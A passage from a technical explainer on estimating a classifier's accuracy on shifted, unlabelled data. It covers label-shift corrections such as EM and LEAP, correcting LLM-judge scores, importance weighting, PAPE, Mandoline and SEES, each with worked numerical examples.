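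The correction works with any classifier whose confusion matrix is invertible, even an inaccurate or badly calibrated one. A user can estimate the class proportions with a second classifier, then weight the deployed model's recalls by those proportions to estimate its accuracy.

### The expectation-maximisation method

Adjusted classify and count uses only the model's final labels, so it treats a positive prediction with 51% confidence like one with 99%. Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 that uses the full probabilities. They meant it mainly for updating a model's probabilities after a change in class proportions, as Moreo notes, but it also estimates the proportions. It is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure that alternates between two calculations until the answer settles:

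1. Start with the source proportions as the estimate q(y).
2. For each target example, multiply the model's probability for each class by q(y)/P(y), then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
3. Average the new probabilities over the target. These averages are the new q(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always starting from the model's original probabilities, until q(y) stops changing.

In the two-input example from the first section, the model's probability of a positive is 0.9 on input a and 0.3 on input b, 60% of the source is positive, and a makes up 25% of the target. The procedure's first average is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 45%, which is the correct share of positives under covariate shift. Under label shift, however, if positives are less common than in the source, the model's probabilities are too high. The next rounds lower them and give 35%, then 29%, and the estimate settles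 at 20%. The updated probability of a positive is then 0.6 on a and 0.067 on b. Averaging the probability of the predicted label over the target gives an accuracy of 85%, which, like the 20% estimate, matches the earlier calculation.

EM's advantage over adjusted classify and count is largest for rare classes. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) compares the two on simulated data in which the inputs of each class follow a bell curve. When a class made up 1% of the target, adjusted classify and count's estimate of its share was off by 110% of the true value, and EM's was off by 30%. At 5%, the errors were 22% and 5%, and at 50%, both were under 2%.

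EM places a stricter requirement on the model. Zhang and colleagues explain that EM is only sure to find the true proportions if the model's probability for every class is correct on the source. It is not enough for the model's confidence in its chosen label to match its accuracy. Neural networks rarely meet this condition on their own, so the model usually needs to be calibrated on labelled source data first. Zhang and colleagues report that EM with a suitable calibration step has outperformed confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons.

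The paper's own method needs a weaker form of calibration. It counts how often each class appears among the most confident predictions, then works through the remaining examples in order of confidence, updating the estimated class proportions after each one. It gave better estimates than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images, but this is limited evidence for preferring it on other data.

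### LEAP: estimating every cell of the table

*A Simple Method for Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Prior Probability Shift* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2024) introduced LEAP, which estimates the target's whole table of true and predicted labels by solving a set of linear equations in which each cell is an unknown. A user can then calculate accuracy, precision, the F1 score or any other measure that depends on the table. Most other accuracy estimators target one measure and need retraining for each new one.

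With two classes there are four cells and four equations. In the worked example they are:

- All four cells add up to 1.
- The two cells with positive predictions add up to 0.34, the share observed in the target.
- The model labels 90% of the positives correctly, as in the source.
- The two cells with true positives and missed positives add up to 0.20, the estimated share of positives.

The solution is the target column of the table above. If c is the share of positive predictions and r the recall on positives, it gives simple formulas:

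Accuracy = 1 + q(2r − 1) − c,  F1 = 2qr / (c + q).

For the example, these give an accuracy of 82% and an F1 score of 0.67, down from 0.86 in the source.

As described so far, LEAP only repeats the earlier calculation, but the user can replace its fourth equation with a better estimate of the class proportions. Volpi and colleagues used KDEy, which fits a smooth curve to the output probabilities for each class and finds the mixture of curves closest to the target data. In tests on 29 two-class datasets, KDEy reduced LEAP's mean absolute error from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points for logistic regression classifiers. Each target sample had only 100 examples, so part of the remaining error was due to chance.

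When the class proportions come from another method, the equations may no longer be consistent with each other. Suppose KDEy estimates the share of positives at 25% instead of 20%. Reweighting the recalls gives an accuracy of 82.5%, but implies that the model labels 37.5% of the target data positive instead of the actual 34%. The LEAP formula matches the 34% and gives an accuracy of 86%, but implies a false positive rate of 15% instead of the measured 20%. If the true share is 20%, the five-point error in the proportions causes a four-point error in LEAP's accuracy estimate but only a half-point error with reweighting.

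*LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) presents two variants of its original method. S-LEAP rescales the source table by the change in each class's share, which amounts to reweighting the recalls. O-LEAP keeps all the equations, including those the original left out, and finds the table that comes closest to satisfying them together. O-LEAP had the lowest errors on average, and S-LEAP did slightly better than the original with less computation. The later section on testing compares LEAP with other kinds of estimator.

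More classes make the problem harder. Within LEAP, adjusted classify and count was adequate for two classes but did much worse on datasets with three to 26 classes. KDEy is the safer choice for those datasets. When the class proportions had barely changed, using the source accuracy as the estimate often gave a smaller error than any of the estimators.

When Volpi and colleagues calculated intervals for LEAP's estimates by repeatedly resampling the data, the intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift*, propose three methods that return an uncertainty with each estimate. One of these methods often achieved the best balance between accurate estimates and useful intervals.

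### Correcting the scores of an AI judge

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. The judge makes mistakes, so the share of answers it marks correct generally differs from the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-class correction to this problem, with the judge as the classifier and "correct answer" and "incorrect answer" as the classes. The graded model's accuracy is the share of correct answers, so the first step alone gives the result.

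The user needs a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. It provides the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it marks correct, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. The corrected accuracy is

(share judged correct + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 and marks 80% of the answers correct, the corrected accuracy is 0.50 / 0.65 = 77%. This judge overestimates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 86% and underestimates it when the true accuracy is above 86%. Two models ten points apart in true accuracy differ by only 6.5 points in the judge's scores.

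The correction adds uncertainty because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. With 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of about seven points either side of 77%. Grading unlimited answers with the judge would only reduce the margin to six points. If people instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers from the model under test, without the judge, the margin would also be about six points.

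For this judge, the correction therefore saves no human labour on a single evaluation. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two answers. The correction still removed most of the bias in the judges' scores. According to their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach at least 85% on both to beat human grading of the same number of answers. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do this on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. A weaker judge may still be worth using if one calibration set can be reused for many evaluations.

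That reuse depends on an invariance like the one in label shift. The judge must mark the same share of correct answers as correct, and the same share of incorrect answers as incorrect, in the calibration set and the new data, but the share of correct answers may change. This makes the correction more robust than the difference estimator used in prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. That estimator subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set. If half the calibration answers are correct, the judge in the example marks 62.5% of them correct and so overrates them by 12.5 points. Subtracting this from 80% gives 67.5%, which is more than nine points too low.

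The invariance fails if the new answers are easier or harder to judge than the old ones. Lee and colleagues mention that length and style may influence a judge. A stronger model might also make subtler mistakes. If the judge's specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.50 on these mistakes, a score of 80% would correspond to a true accuracy of 67%, ten points below the corrected figure. Anyone who switches to grading a different model should therefore have people check some of the new model's answers, especially its wrong ones. Changing the judge or its instructions also invalidates the old calibration set.

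### A nearly singular confusion matrix

The correction divides by the difference between the recall on positives and the false positive rate. If the two are equal, the model's predictions contain no information about the class proportions, and the confusion matrix has no inverse. If they are close, dividing by their small difference turns small errors into large ones.

Suppose a model labels almost everything negative, with a recall of 0.10 on positives and a false positive rate of 0.05. If it labels 6% of the target sample positive, the estimated share of positives is 20% and the estimated accuracy is 78%. If it labels 7% positive, a difference of five examples in a sample of 500, the estimates become 40% and 61%.

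With several classes, the confusion matrix is singular if the model cannot distinguish two of them. For example, if a model labels both viral and bacterial pneumonia as viral, we can estimate from its predictions how common the two are together, but not how common each is. The model's accuracy depends on that split, because it gets all the viral cases right and all the bacterial cases wrong.

The error bounds that Lipton and colleagues prove also grow as the matrix approaches singularity. To check for this problem, the user can resample the source and target data several times and repeat the calculation each time. The estimates will vary widely if the matrix is nearly singular. It may help to use the model's probabilities instead of its labels, or to estimate the proportions with a second classifier that separates the classes better.

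Classes that are rare in the source cause a related problem. In the pneumonia example from Lipton and colleagues, 0.1% of the original patients had the disease, so a source sample of 10,000 would include about ten cases. If the disease becomes common, the accuracy estimate depends heavily on the recall measured on those ten patients.

### Proportions below 0 or above 1

Under label shift, the share of positive predictions must lie between the false positive rate and the recall on positives, which are 20% and 90% for the model in the worked example. If that model labels only 15% of the target data as positive, the correction gives an estimated share of positives of (0.15 − 0.2) / 0.7 = −7%.

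Chance can make an estimated proportion negative. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Prior Shift Adaptation* (2022) attributes negative proportions to inconsistencies between the estimated confusion matrix and the estimated prediction rates. Suppose the estimated false positive rate is 20%. If that estimate is accurate and a target sample of 100 contains no positives, the share of positive predictions will typically be within four points of 20%, so 15% is unremarkable. In a sample of 10,000 the typical deviation is only 0.4 points, so a result of 15% means that either the source sample was too small to measure the false positive rate properly or the shift is not a label shift.

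Software usually hides this sign. LEAP, for example, switches to the closest solution with all cells between 0 and 1, and EM cannot produce a negative proportion. The user should therefore check the result of the plain matrix inversion before accepting a constrained one.

### New classes

The method requires every class in the target data to occur in the source data. The model gets every example of a new class wrong because it cannot predict that class, but the correction counts these examples as members of the old classes. If the estimated accuracy is 82% for the old classes and 5% of the target examples belong to a new class, the true accuracy is about 78%.

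Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, treats this situation as contamination, where part of the target data comes from an unknown distribution. The paper proves that for maximum likelihood estimation, which EM performs, the resulting error in the estimated proportions depends on the amount of contamination, not its distribution. A small new class therefore has a limited effect on the estimated proportions, but the user must still count its examples as errors when estimating accuracy.

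### Changed appearance within a class

The most dangerous failure is a change in what the members of a class look like, because the estimate can still be plausible. Suppose that 30% of the target is positive, but many of these patients have a milder form of the disease, so recall has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6 while the false positive rate is still 0.2. The model labels 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32% of the target positive. The correction then estimates that 17% are positive and that accuracy is 82%, but the true accuracy is 74%.

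With two classes and only the final labels, any share of positive predictions between 20% and 90% fits some value of q, so nothing looks wrong. With the model's scores, the user can repeat the correction at different decision thresholds, measuring the recall and false positive rate again for each. Under label shift, all thresholds should give the same proportions, apart from chance. Suppose a stricter threshold has a recall of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in the source, but detects only 30% of the positives in the target. It labels 12.5% of the target positive, and the correction gives 12% positives instead of 17%. In a target sample of several thousand, that gap is too large to be chance if the source rates are precise. The mixture test in the previous section uses the same information more systematically.

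Neither check detects positives that look exactly like the source's negatives. A user who has reason to suspect such cases, for example because a hospital has started to screen people without symptoms, needs labels for some of the new patients.

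## When only the mix of inputs has changed

Under covariate shift, a user can estimate the target accuracy by importance weighting, which reweights the labelled source examples so that their mix of inputs matches the target's.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Let r(x) be the probability that the model is right on input x. Covariate shift leaves r(x) unchanged, so the target accuracy is

Acc(Q) = Σ_x Q(x) r(x) = Σ_x P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · r(x).

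The second step multiplies and divides by P(x), which requires support overlap, since P(x) must not be zero for any input that occurs in the target. The ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the importance weight of x. The right-hand side is an average over the source, so n labelled source examples are enough to estimate it:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) · c_i,

where c_i is 1 if the model is right on example i and 0 if it is wrong.

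Suppose a source sample has 1,000 images. The model correctly labels 95% of the 900 daytime images and 70% of the 100 night images, so its source accuracy is 92.5%. The target data is 30% daytime images and 70% night images. Each daytime image gets a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, and each night image gets 0.7/0.1 = 7. The 855 correct daytime answers count as 285 and the 70 correct night answers as 490, which gives an estimated target accuracy of 775/1,000 = 77.5%.

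This estimate is less precise than the source accuracy because it depends mostly on 100 night images. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 1,000² / (900 × 1/9 + 100 × 49) = 200.

The 95% margin of error grows from under two points to about six. Labelling 200 random target images would give a similar margin without assuming covariate shift, so a user who can label that many gains little from weighting here.

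### Estimating the weights

In the example, the user only has to count day and night images. Most inputs have too many possible values to count, so the user has to estimate the weights. The usual way is to train a second classifier to distinguish the source from the target:

1. Pool the inputs of both samples and mark each one 0 if it comes from the source and 1 if it comes from the target.
2. Train a classifier to predict this mark. Its output h(x) is the probability that x came from the target.
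3. Convert the output for each source example into a weight, where n_s and n_t are the sizes of the two samples:

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)).

With 1,000 target images in the example, 300 of the 1,200 daytime images in the pool come from the target, so h = 0.25 and the weight is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. For night images, h = 700/800 = 0.875 and the weight is 7.

The classifier's probabilities need to be accurate, especially near 1, where a small error changes the weight a lot. With samples of equal size, an output of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and an output of 0.99 gives 99. A flexible classifier can memorise the source examples it was trained on and give them weights close to zero, so the user should compute the weights for examples it did not see in training.

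Other methods estimate the weights without such a classifier. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the average features of the reweighted source match those of the target, using a large set of features defined by a kernel function. The Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) models the ratio Q(x)/P(x) directly and fits it to bring the reweighted source distribution as close as possible to the target's.

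In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) call kernel mean matching the most popular algorithm for the problem, but point out that its standard guarantee is no better than that of a naive method. The naive method learns from source data to predict where the model is right, then averages those predictions over the target data. Existing theory therefore doesn't explain why kernel mean matching often does better in practice.

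### Dominant weights and the number of examples needed

When a few source examples have most of the weight, the estimate depends heavily on whether the model was right on them. In the example, getting one night image right or wrong changes the estimate by 0.7 points. A source example with a tenth of the total weight would change it by ten points. Signs of this problem are a small effective sample size, a large share of the weight on one source example, and estimates that change a lot when the user resamples the source data.

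Adil and Błasiok prove a bound on how many labelled examples are enough. Let ε be the error the user can tolerate and B a cap on the weights. Suppose that inputs with weights above B/4 make up at most ε of the target, and that the weights come from sufficiently accurate estimates of the two distributions. Then a number of labelled source examples proportional to B²/ε² gives an error of order ε with high probability. Under this bound, halving the error or doubling the cap requires four times as many examples. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so a user can't calculate the exact number of examples from it.

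They also prove that if a share 2ε of the target has weights above B, the user needs at least on the order of B/ε labelled examples, even if the user knows both distributions exactly. For instance, suppose 2% of target inputs have weights above 100. These inputs make up less than 0.02% of the source, so a source sample of 5,000 would contain fewer than one of them on average.

The algorithm behind the first result sets the contribution of any example with an estimated weight above B to zero. In an accuracy estimate, this in effect counts the corresponding target inputs as errors, so the estimate may be too low by up to their share of the target. The user can estimate that share by applying the same cutoff to the target inputs.

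Learning the weights may take far more data than using them. Adil and Błasiok give the first full guarantee for weights from logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier. It applies when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, a class that includes the normal distribution. The number of examples that guarantees an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε⁸, so halving the error multiplies it by 256. This is an upper limit, so real problems may need far fewer. If both distributions are normal and close together, fitting them directly takes a number of examples proportional to d²/ε², where d is the number of input columns.

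### Recalibrating confidence with the weights

Importance weighting ignores the model's confidence on the target inputs. Average confidence uses it but fails if the new mix of inputs spoils the model's calibration. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, combine the two in Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), a method for two-class models on tabular data:

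1. Estimate a weight for each source example with a source-target classifier.
2. Fit a function that converts the model's score into the probability of a positive label, counting each source example according to its weight.
3. Apply this function to the model's scores on the target. The result is the probability that the model is right if it predicted positive, and one minus that probability if it predicted negative.
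4. Average the probabilities of being right over the target.

The same probabilities give an expected confusion matrix. The user can calculate precision or the F1 score from this matrix. The model's own predictions don't change.

In the day-night example, suppose the model is 92.5% confident about every image. It is calibrated on the source, and average confidence would estimate its target accuracy at 92.5%. PAPE's estimate is 77.5%, the weighted share of correct answers at that confidence.

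Białek and colleagues prove that the error of PAPE's accuracy estimate is at most the remaining calibration error on the target. They also argue that PAPE is less noisy than importance weighting because it averages probabilities instead of individual right and wrong answers. They prove this for the case without shift, but their comparison leaves out the noise in the recalibration function, which the user has to fit to the same weighted examples. When all images have the same confidence, as above, PAPE and importance weighting return the same number, with the same effective sample size of 200. They also propose a rule for choosing between the two methods under shift, but it is unreliable because its formula averages the weights over target inputs, whereas importance weighting uses source examples.

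The main test used US census data with five prediction tasks, such as income and employment, in each of the 50 states. The researchers trained five types of model on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After they removed small datasets and models worse than chance, 959 combinations of dataset and model remained, with 36,557 batches.

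A second test used eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with distribution shifts, on subjects such as diabetes and hospital readmission. The table below gives average errors as multiples of the standard error, which is the typical chance variation in the score measured on a batch of 2,000. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points.

| Method | Census, accuracy | Census, F1 | TableShift, accuracy |
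|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 | 1.94 |
| DoC, learned version | 1.13 | 2.56 | 1.74 |
| Recalibration without weights | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.79 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.59 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.52 |

PAPE had the smallest error in every comparison, but its lead over importance weighting was small. For accuracy on the census data, the gap was 0.07 standard errors, or less than a tenth of a percentage point for a model with 80% accuracy. There was little room for improvement, because chance variation alone produces an average error of about 0.8 standard errors when performance is stable. PAPE's advantage was larger when performance had changed a lot. For changes of up to two standard errors, the source accuracy was a good enough estimate.

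Both tests were easier than many real deployments. The census test compares each state with itself one or two years later, but Liu and colleagues found that concept shift is most severe between places. In the TableShift test, the researchers fitted the estimators partly on labelled data from the shifted population, which a user without target labels would not have.

A later version of the paper by Białek and colleagues adds an artificial dataset with 20 features in which only the mix of inputs changes. PAPE again had the lowest errors overall, and its estimates stayed close to the true values under the largest shifts.

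Three of the paper's four authors work for NannyML, a venture-backed company that sells model monitoring. NannyML's documentation page *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation* presents PAPE as a successor to the company's earlier estimator. The company has a commercial interest in the result, so a test by an outside group would be stronger evidence. Kivimäki and colleagues, whose team included three of PAPE's authors, had earlier found that the ranking of simpler estimators under covariate shift depended heavily on the case.

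### Target inputs unlike any in the source

Weighting cannot make up for a lack of overlap between the kinds of input in the two samples. Adil and Błasiok note that when there is no overlap at all, even knowing both distributions exactly doesn't help.

Partial overlap is easier to miss. Suppose all 1,000 source images show daytime scenes, the model is right on 95% of them, and 70% of the target is night. Each source image then has a weight of 0.3, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 1,000. Many users keep estimates below 100% by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, and they would get 95% here.

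A user can detect the problem by checking the average weight before dividing by the sum. With full overlap, the true weights average 1 over the source. Here they average 0.3, the share of the target that the source covers. Another sign is a source-target classifier that gives many held-out target inputs a probability near 1 of coming from the target.

When the source covers only part of the target, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. If the source covers 90% of the target and the estimated accuracy on that part is 80%, the overall accuracy is between 72% and 82%, depending on how the model does on the remaining 10%.

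Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, use the pessimistic end of this range for image classifiers. Their method counts the model as wrong on any image too far from its training data, where its confidence is unreliable, and uses average thresholded confidence (ATC) for the rest:

1. Take each image's embedding, the list of numbers the network computes just before its final layer.
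2. For each image in a labelled source sample, calculate the average distance to its 25 nearest neighbours among the training images.
3. Set a threshold that 99% of these distances fall below. A refined version sets one for each class.
4. Estimate the accuracy as the share of target images that are within the distance threshold and also above ATC's confidence threshold.

If 850 of 1,000 target images pass the confidence threshold but 60 of those 850 are too far away, the estimated accuracy falls from 85% to 79%.

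Roschewitz and Glocker tested the method on 13 image classification tasks, using 18 to 259 models per task. The version with class-specific distance thresholds reduced ATC's mean absolute error by 30% on the median task. The table shows some of the results in percentage points.

| Change from source to target | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected to resemble the old test set (ImageNet-V2) | 1.9 | 0.6 |
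| Photographs to sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Different staining of tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (iCam) | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 46.0 | 26.2 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers (MNIST to SVHN) | 49.5 | 16.0 |

The check helped most where ATC had failed badly, but errors of 16 and 26 points are still too large for most decisions. It made the estimates worse for the wildlife cameras. Roschewitz and Glocker attribute this to missing classes in the labelled source sample, which led to a poor distance threshold.

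The method can underestimate accuracy because it counts images far from the familiar data as errors, and the model may label some of them correctly. Even without a shift, about 1% of images fall outside the threshold, so the estimate can be up to a percentage point lower than ATC's. After a drastic change, such as from photographs to cartoons, the check may reject many images that the model labels correctly. Roschewitz and Glocker argue that underestimating accuracy is safer than overestimating it. If the check rejects a large part of the target data, the low estimate mainly reflects the rule for distant images, and the user should label some of them.

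### Why tables suit weighting better than raw images and text

Small differences between the samples add up when inputs have many features. Suppose the features are independent, and each is present in 50% of source examples and 60% of target examples. With 1,000 source examples and exact weights, the effective sample size is about 680 for ten features but only about 20 for 100 features. A photograph has millions of pixel values, which are far from independent, but two sets of photographs can still differ in many ways.

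Many of these differences have nothing to do with whether the model is right. A source-target classifier might recognise images from a new camera by their sensor noise, or a new batch of reviews by the product names. It then gives nearly all source examples weights close to zero, and the few it mistakes for target examples dominate the estimate. A sign of this problem is that the classifier separates the two samples almost perfectly on examples it did not see in training.

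A table with a few well-chosen columns avoids much of this problem, and Białek and colleagues say that PAPE works best on such data. In their test on employment data from California, smaller batches of target data increased the errors of all methods, and those of importance weighting grew most.

For images and text, the user can estimate the weights from a shorter description of each input, such as an embedding or a few attributes that a person has named. Garg and colleagues note that the weighted estimate is still consistent if the label probabilities given this description stay the same. The description must also determine the model's prediction, or the model's chance of being right given the description must stay the same. Leaving out irrelevant details increases the effective sample size, but the estimate can be biased if the description lacks something that affects accuracy.

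### A hidden cause that changes the labels

Importance weighting also fails under concept shift. If a courier's model predicts late deliveries from distance and weekday, weighting can correct for a rise in long-distance orders but not for a strike that begins at the same time.

Checking the weights does not reveal this problem, because they can average 1 and have a large effective sample size even when the estimate is badly wrong. PAPE fails for the same reason, because it recalibrates the model against the old labels. A distance check would not detect the strike either, since the distances and weekdays resemble those in the old data.

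Records of events such as strikes, or a few target labels, may reveal the problem. If the weighted estimate is 77.5%, the accuracy on 100 randomly chosen target examples should be within about eight points of it, ignoring the estimate's own error. A much larger gap suggests a hidden cause or poor weights, but a sample of 100 is too small to detect a difference of a few points.

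## When the changed attributes can be named

A user who knows what has changed, for example that more photographs now show night scenes, can reweight the source sample by that attribute alone and ignore the other differences. The estimate is correct if, for each value of the attribute, the model is right equally often in the source and target samples. Naming every attribute that matters is hard, and so is noticing which ones have changed together.

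### Night and rain

Suppose a model labels road scenes. In the source data, 20% of the images were taken at night and 20% in rain, with the two conditions independent. In the target data, half the images were taken on rainy nights and the other half had neither condition.

| | Share of source | Share of target | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 50% | 95% |
| Night only | 16% | 0% | 85% |
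| Rain only | 16% | 0% | 85% |
| Both | 4% | 50% | 50% |

The model's accuracy is 90% on the source and 72.5% on the target. A user who names night as the only changed attribute finds that the model's source accuracy is 78% on night images and 93% on day images. Half of the target images are night images, so the user estimates the target accuracy at 85.5%.

A user might name both attributes but weight them separately. Night images then get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and day images get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The user calculates weights for rainy and dry images in the same way, then multiplies each image's two weights. The reweighted source has the right proportions of night images and rainy images, but 25% of its images show rain at night instead of 50%, so the estimate is 78.75%. The user gets the correct 72.5% only by giving each of the four combinations its own weight.

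The better estimates are also less precise. With 1,000 source images, the effective sample size is 640 when the weights match night alone, 410 when they match both attributes separately and 150 when they match both jointly. The joint estimate has the smallest because it depends heavily on the 40 images of rainy nights. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so a user can rarely weight each one separately and has to choose which to match.

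### Mandoline

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *MANDOLINE*, introduced a method that lets the user make this choice. It relies on slicing functions, which are yes-or-no rules, written by a person, that mark examples with a given attribute. A slicing function can read a stored label, such as the time of day, or apply a rough rule, such as searching for the word "not" to find negated sentences. The method works as follows:

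1. The user writes the slicing functions and runs them on both samples. This turns each image or text into a short row of yes-or-no answers.
2. The user states which functions are correlated, such as night and rain. Each function can have at most one partner.
3. For each function, the user states how reliable its answers are.
4. An extension of KLIEP fits the weights on half of the source. If the functions are perfectly reliable, the weighted source matches the target's share of every attribute and of every linked pair.
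5. The estimate is the weighted share of correct answers in the other half of the source.

In the example, Mandoline gives 72.5% if the user links night and rain, and 78.75% if not.

Mandoline needs slicing functions only for attributes that both change between the samples and matter to the task. Every combination of these attributes in the target must also occur in the source. Attributes that change but don't matter, such as the sensor noise of a new camera, can be entirely new in the target because the weights don't depend on them. In one simulation, a meaningless feature was present in every target example but few source examples. Ordinary importance weighting failed when the feature was rare enough in the source, while Mandoline's relative error was 0.01.

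The remaining kind is the hidden attribute, which changes and matters but has no slicing function. Chen and colleagues prove that the bias this causes is limited by how much the hidden attribute's distribution changes within the named groups. If rain fell on 20% of nights and 20% of days in both samples, the user could safely ignore rain. In the example, rain goes from 20% to 100% of night images and from 20% to none of the day images. The limit is too loose to be a margin of error, since here it allows an error of 100 points when the actual error is 13. The user also can't calculate the limit without data on the hidden attribute.

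### Unreliable slicing functions

The reliability figures in step 3 are harder to supply than they look, because the user needs separate figures for the source and target samples. Suppose a brightness rule flags 90% of night images and 10% of day images as night. In the source, 69% of the flagged images show night, but in the target 90% do, because night is more common there.

The correction also changes nothing if the rule makes the same mistakes in both samples. A flagged source image gets a corrected weight of 0.69 × 2.5 + 0.31 × 0.625 = 1.92. The rule flags 50% of the target and 26% of the source, so the uncorrected weight is also 0.50/0.26 = 1.92. With or without the correction, a user who names only night gets about 87.6% instead of 85.5%, because some of the flagged source images are easier daytime scenes. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that the correction reduced the error.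 It can do so only when the rule's reliability differs between samples for reasons other than the attribute's frequency, so a more accurate rule is the better remedy.

### How well Mandoline works

The main tests covered images and text. In CelebA, a model classifies faces as male or female, and the share of blurry photographs rises from 1% to 30%. In CivilComments, a model detects toxic comments, and the shift changes the share of comments that mention each of eight identities, such as women. In the third test, natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The source dataset, SNLI, covers one genre, and the target, MNLI, covers several. The table shows average errors in percentage points. "Best weighting" is the most accurate of three standard importance-weighting methods.

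| Test | Attributes used | Assume no change | Best weighting | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (ResNet-50 model) | Blurry or not | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| CivilComments | Eight identities | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI, three answers | Model's prediction and uncertainty | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| SNLI to MNLI, two answers | Model's prediction and uncertainty | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

When the attributes covered the whole change, Mandoline's error on faces was about a third of the best alternative's, but a source-target classifier did better on comments. The researchers had created both changes, so they knew exactly which attributes to use. When they replaced the stored identity labels for the comments with simple keyword searches, such as "man" or "men" for male, Mandoline's error was still only 0.10 points.

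The move from SNLI to MNLI is a more realistic test, because the attributes covered only part of the change. Mandoline's error was about half that of the best weighting method when the task had two possible answers, and about a third lower when it had three. Across the eight models tested, its largest error with three answers was 5.9 points, compared with 14.6 for the best alternative. However, the attributes were the model's own predictions and uncertainty, so nobody had to name what had changed. Used this way, Mandoline resembles a general-purpose estimator, and it assumes that the model is right equally often in both samples at a given prediction and level of uncertainty.

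Uncertainty alone also worked fairly well for models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Moving from IMDB film reviews to Twitter posts reduced accuracy by up to 23 points, and the estimates were off by an average of 4.7 points. For Amazon reviews, the estimates were off by an average of 0.2 points.

Accuracy estimates can be far off when the slicing functions miss an attribute that changed, as a test on HANS shows. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that assume a sentence follows from another because it reuses the same words. In SNLI, the second sentence does not follow from the first in only 1.7% of such pairs, compared with half of them in HANS. With a slicing function for reused words, the estimates were off by 16.9 points on average, because the function captured the rise in such pairs but not the change in their correct answers. Adding functions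 for signs of contradiction reduced the error to 11.8 points, functions for sentence structure to 6.9, and the model's uncertainty to 5.9.

The error fell to 0.6 points when the researchers added the output of a source-target classifier, but this result provides little evidence about estimation without labels. They had moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the source, and the classifier separated those examples perfectly from the rest. The estimate was therefore close to an accuracy measured on labelled target data.

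### Sparse joint shift: labels and a few columns change together

In HANS, the correct answers changed together with an attribute of the inputs. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* introduces an assumption for such cases, called sparse joint shift, which suits tables. The labels and a few columns may change together in any way, but the other columns keep their distribution among examples with the same label and the same values in the changed columns:

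Q(x_other | x_changed, y) = P(x_other | x_changed, y).

The shift is label shift if no column changes, and label shift within each value of the column if one column changes. A user who can name that column can therefore correct the rows with each value separately.

For example, suppose a model predicts who will test positive for a virus, and half of the people in both the source and the target are old. In the source, 40% of each age group test positive. The model has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for the old, and a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for the young. In the target, it labels 76% of the old and 35% of the young as positive. The two-class correction gives a true positive share of (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7 = 80% for the old and (0.35 − 0.1)/0.5 = 50% for the young. Accuracy is then 88% for the old and 75% for the young, or 81.5% overall. A user who ignored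 age and corrected both groups together would estimate an accuracy of 78%.

The paper's algorithm, SEES, is for users who can't name the changed columns. It looks for weights that depend only on the label and a few columns, and that make the inputs of the weighted source match those of the target. There are two versions:

- SEES-d, for columns with a limited number of values, tries every set of m columns, where the user chooses m. For each set, a linear regression finds the weights that best reproduce how often the column values and the model's predictions occur together in the target. The algorithm keeps the set with the smallest mismatch.
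- SEES-c, for continuous columns, builds the weights from simple functions of the columns and penalises weights that depend on many of them. (The published formula has the wrong sign and would reward them.)

Both versions then multiply each source example's result (right or wrong) by its weight. The selected columns may also explain the change in accuracy.

### When the inputs determine the answer

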